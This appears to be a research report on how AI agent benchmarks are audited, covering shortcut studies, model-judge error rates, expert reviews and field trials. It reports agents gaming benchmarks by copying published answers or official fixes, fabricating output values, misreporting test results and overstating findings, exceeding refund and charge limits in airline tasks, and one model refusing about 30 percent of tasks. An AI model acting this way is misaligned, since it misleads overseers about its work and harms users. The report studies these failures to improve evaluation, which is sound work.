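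### Logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues analysed 2,184 logs from four of the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard: CORE-Bench Hard, the airline part of τ-bench, AssistantBench (research questions to answer on the web) and SciCode (scientific programming). They used GPT-5 as the model judge.

On AssistantBench, agents came across a published answer eight times, either in the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, or in a research paper. These can't be counted as eight false passes, because the agents didn't always use the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once carried on without it, and GPT-4.1 ignored one it had found in a paper's summary. On CORE-Bench, o4-mini guessed some results from general knowledge, and DeepSeek V3 wrote made-up values to a file after the original script kept failing.

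In the airline logs, some agents took actions that would have cost real customers money. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100. Benchmarks normally score such an attempt zero, the same as when an agent admits that it can't help, even though an airline would much prefer the admission.

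All of the published airline examples came from a scaffold that shows the model sample conversations before each task. The file of samples in τ-bench's official code included conversations from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the evaluations, and they discarded the scores. The leak should have raised the agents' scores, so it doesn't explain the wrong charges, but it makes this scaffold a poor guide to how often they happen.

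The leaderboard's figures also depend on how the researchers worded their rubrics. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged an obstacle in the scaffold or environment in 56 percent of failed attempts and only 2 percent of successful ones. But the rubric counted an obstacle only if the attempt ended without a final answer, which almost guarantees failure, so the difference is not strong evidence that obstacles cause failure.

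People checked 116 of GPT-5's flags and agreed with 87 to 100 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. But they did not check any flags from the rubric for shortcuts or measure how many cases GPT-5 missed.

### When the score is too low

Logs can also show that an agent is more capable than its score suggests. Kirgis and colleagues examined results from 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks had faults, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's rules. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

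Removing any 25 tasks that agents never solve reliably would double the score, so the result depends on whether the removed tasks really were faulty. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same 50 tasks and agreed with the verdict on 41, which is fairly good evidence that they were.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the rules forbid. The same logs also show that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tasks, a weakness that their similar pass^5 scores did not reflect.

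Refusals can also make a score too low. Mohl and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute found one model refused about 30 percent of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer. A grader would record each refusal as a failure, so a reader could mistake the model's unwillingness for inability.

### An audit of 15 benchmarks

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the widest comparison of benchmarks, covering 2,385 logs from 15 of them. The researchers' software first flags passages that might involve a shortcut. A model judge, by default GPT-5.5, then decides whether the evaluation made an unintended shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Finally, the software checks that the evidence the judge cites exists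 in the records.

A shortcut is supposed to count only if the agent uses it and earns credit by doing so. An attempt can count even if the agent did nothing dishonest. In one WildClawBench task, for example, the agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full marks for an empty submission.

| Benchmark | Logs | Affected | Which logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | All passes by two models |
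| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | One per task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Suspicious logs only |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Suspicious logs only |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% | Not preselected |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 9.4% | Suspicious logs only |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 8.7% | Not preselected |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 7.7% | Suspicious logs only |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 5.7% | Suspicious logs only |
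| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | Not preselected |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 1.0% | Not preselected |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test suites | 820 | 0% | Not preselected |

In five rows, the percentages cover only logs that the researchers had already selected as suspicious, so the share across the whole benchmark could be much lower, and the rows can't be ranked against each other. The last row combines five sets of logs with no affected attempts, four of them from internal test suites that outsiders can't check. Agents can't look up answers to unpublished tasks, which could explain the clean result, but the auditors' employer also has an interest in that result.

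AutoLab's 66.7 percent is the share of tasks that had a shortcut available, whether or not the agent took it, so it means something different from the other figures in the table. According to the paper's appendix, 24 of AutoLab's 36 long research and engineering tasks had one. In one of those 24, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The expected results were in a folder it could read, but it ignored them and wrote a proper program. In another, the agent had to search for an efficient way to sort 16 numbers, but it took the shortcut of submitting a well-known published solution. The paper's abstract describes the 66.7 percent as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", which readers could easily take to mean that agents cheated on two-thirds of the tasks.

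OpenAI designed the Frontier Science benchmark to test scientific research skills, but many of its answers are in published papers. GPT-5.5 passed 59 percent of its 480 attempts, and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed 44 percent of its 480. An audit found that most of these passes came from finding the source paper and copying its solution. Without those passes, the scores would fall to 21 and 13 percent. The models might have solved some of those tasks without the papers, so these are the lowest scores consistent with the audit.

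The judge found that 65.0 percent of GPT-5.5's passes and 69.7 percent of Kimi K2.6's were affected. Shao and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the protocol is the cause, because two models from different companies had the same tasks and the same route to the answers, and both used it in most of their passes. The comparison is suggestive, but the number of passes is small enough that Kimi K2.6's true rate could be anywhere from 4 points below GPT-5.5's to 13 points above it. The other benchmarks provide further support. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the remaining logs, and its rate varied from zero to about a fifth depending on the benchmark, though that comparison is also uncertain because the logs were preselected.

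To estimate how much a shortcut raises a score, Shao and colleagues also subtracted the score without it from the score with it. In the five cases for which they had both scores, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases simply happened to allow a comparison, so they can't provide an average for agent benchmarks. The lowest figure, 0.447 for Frontier Science, appears to be the gap between attempts that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the rest, which averaged 0.403. An experiment that blocked access to the papers would give better evidence of the shortcut's effect, because agents may find the papers more easily for some questions than for others.

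### What was possible and what agents did

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) showed that near-perfect scores were possible on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Agents in ordinary evaluations have used such shortcuts far less consistently, and some have hardly used them at all.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched agent logs from their own institution, CAISI, for cheating. Agents succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3 percent of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The highest share was 4.8 percent, on an internal cybersecurity benchmark with a gap in its scoring. These figures are lower bounds, and they are shares of all logs, including failed attempts, so the shares of passes would be higher.

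On some benchmarks, thorough searches have found few or no shortcuts. *AGORA* (2026), which presents a test of reasoning about workplace documents, reports that its makers read all 413 correct attempts by the two strongest models and found no shortcuts. *TensorBench* (2026) reports that two model judges checked 1,393 attempts at programming tasks. Five of the seven agents took shortcuts in at most 1.5 percent of their attempts with a settled verdict. In both cases, the benchmark's makers ran the check themselves.

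SWE-Bench Pro is at the other extreme. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing logs from five benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that an agent had knowingly used an improper method and that this had affected its grade, or was meant to. The most common problem was access to the official fix through a project's history.

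| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

These figures suggest that the rate depends on the model as well as the protocol. The benchmark can make a fix available, but GPT-5.1 hardly ever used one on the tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol often did. Luo and colleagues don't conclude that models learned to cheat and were then trained out of it. They had not given every model the same access to project histories and the internet, so some of the rise or fall could come from changes in the set-up. The percentages also count a task if any one of a model's passing attempts broke the rules, so models with more attempts per task had more chances to be caught.

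The two Fable models provide some evidence of how much copying had helped. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. A model that stops copying may fail a task rather than solve it properly, and its score will then drop even if its programming is no worse.

### How often the judges are wrong

The rates in all of these studies depend on judges that make mistakes. Shao and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science logs. The human labelers found that the agent had copied from the source in 38 of them. The judge correctly flagged 29 of those 38 and wrongly flagged 2 others. If those logs are typical, the 67.0 percent is an underestimate.

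Mohl and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the same detectors to several benchmarks with different rules. GPT-5.4 caught 70 percent of the cases in which an agent had improper access to the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42 percent. GPT-5.4 also flagged 16 percent of the logs that human reviewers considered clean, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 5 percent.

Because most logs are clean, a false-alarm rate of 16 percent can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 130 of 1,000 logs have a real problem, roughly the share these results imply. GPT-5.4 would catch 91 of them but also flag 139 of the 870 clean logs. It would flag 23 percent of all logs when only 13 percent have a problem, and six in ten of its flags would be wrong. A flag count that nobody has checked is therefore poor evidence of how much cheating took place.

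Many false alarms came from missing context. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack deliberately vulnerable software, the judges flagged almost every log for access to hidden information, although finding it is part of the task. Human labels are imperfect too. Two of Luo and colleagues' researchers independently labelled 39 logs and agreed on the full verdict for 31, with one of them consistently stricter. The team's model judges matched the researchers on all 31, but that test excluded the eight logs on which the researchers disagreed.

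Detecting rare behaviour requires reading many logs. If a fraction *r* of logs have a problem and a reviewer catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding nothing in *n* logs is (1 − *rs*)^*n*. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who catches 80 percent of problems must read about 75 logs and find none to rule out a rate of 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent, the lowest that Hamin and Edelman found, would take about 3,700 logs. One of the internal suites in Shao and colleagues' table had only 60. Even if their judge catches 76 percent of problems there, as it did on Frontier Science, finding none in 60 logs doesn't rule out a rate of 6 percent with the same confidence.

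### Withheld logs and disputed look-ups

Outsiders can't make any of these checks without the logs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, and the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs too. But AI companies generally don't publish the logs behind the scores they announce with new models. Kirgis and colleagues expect companies to object that publishing logs would put answers into future training data or reveal trade secrets and private information. These are reasonable objections to publishing logs, but much weaker objections to showing them to an independent evaluator under agreed conditions.

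People reading the same log can disagree about whether the agent cheated. Luo and colleagues look for evidence that the agent knew what it was doing. Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to test and how the task works in practice. Shao and colleagues avoid judging the agent, and point out that an ordinary web search can make a score misleading without breaking any rule. If an agent finds the source paper for a Frontier Science question, it may therefore not have cheated by Luo and colleagues' standard, even though its score is misleading by Shao and colleagues'.

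If an agent has permission to search the web and finds the right answer there, its success is evidence that it can find and use published research, but not that it can work out results for itself, because copying a paper's solution doesn't show that it could answer a question nobody has answered yet. Some people would count the success anyway, since a sensible researcher would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so what matters is whether the success would survive a small change in the conditions.

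Hamin and Edelman recommend writing clear rules into the task and agreeing on what agents may use on each benchmark. That would settle many arguments about web searches, but not all of those about prior knowledge. In one CVE-Bench log, Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a data-viewing program. It used the program's secret key without searching for it, apparently remembering the key from training. A human attacker might know the key too. The model judges and the human reviewer all rated the attempt as only a possible violation.

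## Expert review and field trials of open-ended work

Clear rules can settle whether an agent cheated, but not whether its work was good. Software has tests, however faulty, whereas a person has to judge the quality of a market report, a floor plan or a piece of research. Evidence about this kind of work comes from such judgements, or from field trials that measure what happens when people use AI in their jobs.

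### Why a report has no answer key

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether to change its laundry supplier. Parts of the agent's report, such as the prices it quotes, can be marked right or wrong, but the report as a whole can't. Two good reports could use different evidence and reach opposite recommendations, and a report with no false statements could be useless because it omits the cost of ending the current contract.

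A reviewer has to decide what counts, how much weight to give each fault and what score is good enough. Suppose two reviewers agree on all the details of an agent's report and give it 9 out of 10 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 8 for clarity. One puts 60 percent of the weight on accuracy, divides the rest equally and arrives at 7.8. The other puts 60 percent on completeness and arrives at 5.8. If the passing score is 7, only the first reviewer accepts the report, and if it is 5, both do. A third reviewer might also mark it down for its layout, which the first two never considered. An answer key could not settle these differences, because they come from the reviewers' standards rather than from mistakes.

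Even experts with detailed instructions disagree a lot. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that about half the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

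### Agreement beyond chance

The share of verdicts on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *A* is the share of pieces on which the reviewers agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

Suppose two reviewers each pass 60 of 100 pieces and agree on 80. If each had chosen their 60 at random, on average both would pass 36 percent of the pieces (0.6 × 0.6) and both would fail 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

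The NeurIPS figures imply a much lower kappa. If the committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers, and each rejected half of what the other accepted, each must have accepted about a quarter. They would then agree on 62.5 percent of papers by chance, and they agreed on about 75 percent, so kappa is about 0.33. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI-written paper is good. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the acceptances.

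High agreement can also be worthless when nearly everything fails. If two reviewers each pass 5 of 100 pieces and agree on 90, kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would give 90.5. This matters for new benchmarks on which agents still fail almost every task. Kappa also can't show that reviewers are right, since two people with the same blind spot will agree with each other. (Disagreement isn't confined to reports and papers either: OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro often differed on what was wrong with a task.)

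### What a lenient grader does to a score

The formula for a grader's errors applies to human reviewers and model judges as well as to tests. Suppose an agent does good work on 30 percent of its tasks, and a grader accepts 95 percent of good work and 15 percent of bad work. The score is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.285 + 0.105 = 0.39.

The agent scores 39 percent, and more than a quarter of the work the grader accepted is bad. An agent that did only bad work would still score 15 percent.

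An evaluator who knows the two acceptance rates can reverse the calculation by subtracting the rate for bad work from the score and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.39 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.30. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate these rates by having experts check a sample. If the grader accepted six of 40 bad pieces in the sample, the estimated rate for bad work would be 15 percent, but the Wilson interval would run from about 7 to 29 percent, and the corrected score could be anything from about 15 to 36 percent. The correction also assumes that the experts are right, which is uncertain when the work is open-ended.

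### Model judges against human experts

Experts are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a model judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with experts on 1,302 logs of agents working on websites. At least 30 percent of the attempts that each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders were usually right when they passed an attempt, but they recognised only about 56 percent of the attempts that experts counted as successes. Replacing the rules with a model judge would therefore have changed the scores from too low to often too high.

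Judges may do better when experts first break the work into small requirements. *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics, which were developed with the papers' authors, contain 8,316 requirements. The best model judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders. F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of real passes it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Much of the subjective judgment happens before grading, when the rubric's writers decide what counts and how much. Such a rubric would be harder to write for a question nobody has answered yet.

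Judges can also review how an agent worked. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had models read entire sessions between coding agents and simulated users. The models rated the result, how well the agent followed instructions and used tools, its avoidable mistakes, and how pleasant it was to work with. The reviews caught problems that a narrow test would miss, such as agents claiming in their final reports that all checks had passed when the log showed failures.

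Across 15 systems, the ratings correlated with the share of formal checks passed, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.69. Systems that pass more checks tend to get better reviews, but the relationship is loose, and the small number of systems makes it uncertain. The correlation for the end result was 0.65, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. We also can't tell from a low correlation whether the judge or the test is right when they disagree. Podivilov and colleagues, whose company makes a coding agent, had the impression from small informal trials that the judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but they have left a formal study for later.

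### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, then had the papers' own authors review the agents' work. The agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

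One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments, and full web access.

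The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans only fixed a bug in the scaffold, handled other logistics, gave the agents a 24-hour extension and asked them to rewrite the papers more clearly. Both reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own, and each found some minor results interesting.

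They still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the one on detection got a 1. The detection agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and identified five kinds of failure.

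| Weakness | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Judging what is good enough to publish | Relied on small sets of hand-picked or synthetic data and presented weak negative results as findings |
| Responding creatively to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments |
| Abandoning a failed approach | Made small changes but never started again; one agent ruled out six ideas in 14 hours and kept to its negative conclusion |
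| Managing time and money | Used less than half of the model budget |
| Remembering instructions | Exceeded the page limit and cut short the required period of exploration |

The second weakness is surprising because the agents had good criticism available. Each could send its paper to a model acting as a reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The reviewer raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. It was also more generous than the experts, usually calling the papers weak rejects. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the model recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. They would need to test it on good papers as well before concluding that models can judge research better than they can do it.

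A weak scaffold could have caused some of the failures. The bug in OpenClaw made one agent lose its working context 14 times and the other five times. The researchers therefore repeated the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw many of the same failures. This agent found real data of the right kind, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the others had left most of theirs unused. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw a similar contrast in Claude Mythos 5, which solved some hard software tasks that no earlier public model had solved in METR's tests but chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

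### Unblinded reviewers and a sample of two

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already worked out their own answers to the same questions, either of which could have made them harsher. They are also co-authors of the study that reports their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the first two problems, and say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They acknowledge that this view could have affected which questions they chose, how they designed the test and which failures they noticed in the logs. Their co-authors disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame faulty reasoning or the agents' inability to back out of an early commitment.

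To limit these problems, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions before they saw any results. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent. The results did not simply confirm the collaborators' pessimism, though they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The team also released the expert reviews, and it published logs and agent-written work where the original paper was already public.

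Bias probably didn't decide these two verdicts. Even if each reviewer had given one more point, both papers would have stayed in the lower half of the scale, and faults such as excess pages don't depend on taste. The small number of papers is a bigger limitation. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30 percent of the time, two attempts would both fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). Even with a 75 percent success rate, both would fail about one time in 16. We can therefore infer very little from the two rejections about how often agents would succeed. The reviews and logs are stronger evidence because they show the same weaknesses recurring in several runs and how those weaknesses led to bad papers. They don't show whether agents would have the same trouble with less ambitious questions, or how much of the work inside AI companies is this open-ended.

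### Write-ups that claim too much

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested research ability on a task with a measurable result. It asked agents to invent a model-training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

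A reviewer who had only the write-ups would have overrated the work. Epoch could see the exaggeration because it had a number to compare the write-ups with. A report on hospital laundry would have no such number, so the reviewer would have to check its claims against the sources or the log.

Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their agents' final papers. Subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The agents tended to start with exciting claims and drop them when the evidence didn't support them. The two studies used different models and tasks, and each was small, so neither can show how often agents exaggerate in general. The instruction to double-check subagents may have helped, but nobody tested the same agents without it.

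### Freelance projects beside a professional's work

Comparing two pieces of work is easier than judging how good one is on its own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, that a professional has already completed. An agent gets the same brief and files. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's at least as good. The index is the share of projects on which most evaluators say yes.

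When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch material, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a result near 41 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so chance can't explain a rise of almost 39 points. For leniency to explain the whole rise, evaluators would have had to start accepting roughly 40 percent of bad work, which seems very unlikely when they have the professional's version for comparison. Anthropic benefits from the high figure, and readers would need the evaluators' individual verdicts to judge how reliable it is.

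If evaluators always preferred one piece of work to the other, a second professional as good as the first would score about 50 percent on the index, not 100 percent. Only ties would raise that score. An agent at 41.3 percent may therefore be closer to an ordinary professional than it appears. However, the index compares only finished files, so it leaves out a freelancer's ability to ask the client questions and revise the work. It also counts a small flaw and a corrupt file as equal failures, although a client would consider the corrupt file worse.

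### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

Software is useful for comparing automatic scores with expert judgement, because the same piece of work can have both. Maintainers, the programmers responsible for an open-source project, decide whether to merge proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs). In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not make the requested change or broke other code, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards.

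METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. Without this control, METR would have blamed the agents for disagreement that exists between maintainers anyway. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, and the estimate of roughly half includes that adjustment.

The adjustment corrects for good work that maintainers rejected but not for bad work they accepted, so the agents could be somewhat worse than the adjusted figure suggests. They could also be better in practice, because human contributors normally revise a patch after receiving a maintainer's comments, and METR's agents had no chance to do so. The result is good evidence that a test score overstates how much of an agent's code is ready to use, but weaker evidence about what an agent could produce with feedback.

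An earlier METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), found an even bigger difference on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of attempts, but none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge. They lacked tests or documentation, or were badly formatted. Programmers could fix many of these faults quickly, so a patch that isn't ready may still save them time, which neither the tests nor the maintainers' verdicts measure.

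### Developers who felt faster

A field trial can measure the time directly. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects the developers knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent longer).

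The trial covered a small group of experts working on code they already knew, with tools from early 2025, so it does not support the general claim that AI slows programmers down, although it is often quoted as proof. For evaluation, the more lasting finding is that people can badly misjudge how a tool affects their own work. The developers did not notice that they were slower, and a survey would have recorded a gain of a fifth.

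METR (2026) published an update in February on a larger follow-up trial. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR distrusted these figures because the trial had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks, and many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones for which AI helps most, and random assignment can't correct for their absence, so the trial likely underestimates the gain.

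METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tries to get around this problem. Everyone in the pilot had the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. This meant that nobody had to give up AI and participants couldn't choose which tasks to submit. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the pilot can only compare one model with another, and it used a task whose results a computer can measure. It doesn't show how much faster people would be at choosing a research question or writing a sound report.

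### Longer tasks and weaker yardsticks

METR is best known for the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of human work. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the usual version, if *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

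where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. It means that the agent would succeed on about half of the tasks of that length if they resembled those in the collection.

The method needs tasks hard enough for agents to fail and measurements of how long people take on them, and both are getting scarcer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. The lack of long tasks made the results very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus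 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated time horizon. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) later corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those for older models less.

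Outside analysts have more confidence in the trend than in any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

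Describing tasks by their length also hides differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal data, agents needed no human help on an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Tenfold increases in the time horizon also don't all represent the same progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

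For its November 2026 report, METR added longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The results on judgement were weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by AI models and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to be cautious about using them to judge open-ended work.

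Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These verbal ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and they reflect one organisation's judgement of what it would use. As Faisal notes, there were few judgement tasks, and most of the human times for the new collection were estimates.

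It is therefore hard to say how far the rapid progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its own researchers use agents, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do less well on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. The models are improving on both, however. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours.

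Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at a success rate of 80 percent, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. These ratios compare different tasks, use estimated human times and rely on a projection from other benchmark scores instead of METR's direct measurements, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's own account. METR's original tasks came with instructions and a grader, while an employee may give an agent a vague request, leave out context that colleagues would know, and decide what is good enough only after seeing the result.

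## Surveys of what papers and product launches disclose

Readers can allow for a faulty grader or a tight time limit only if the people who publish a score explain how they got it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then listed what a reader would need to know and counted how much of it well-known papers supply.

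### Twelve papers and five fields

They chose twelve papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and GAIA, test agents. The other four are older static tests of programming (HumanEval and MBPP), arithmetic (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). An auditor gave each paper 1 for full disclosure in a field, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, then averaged the scores for the fields that applied.

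| Field | What a reader needs to know | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
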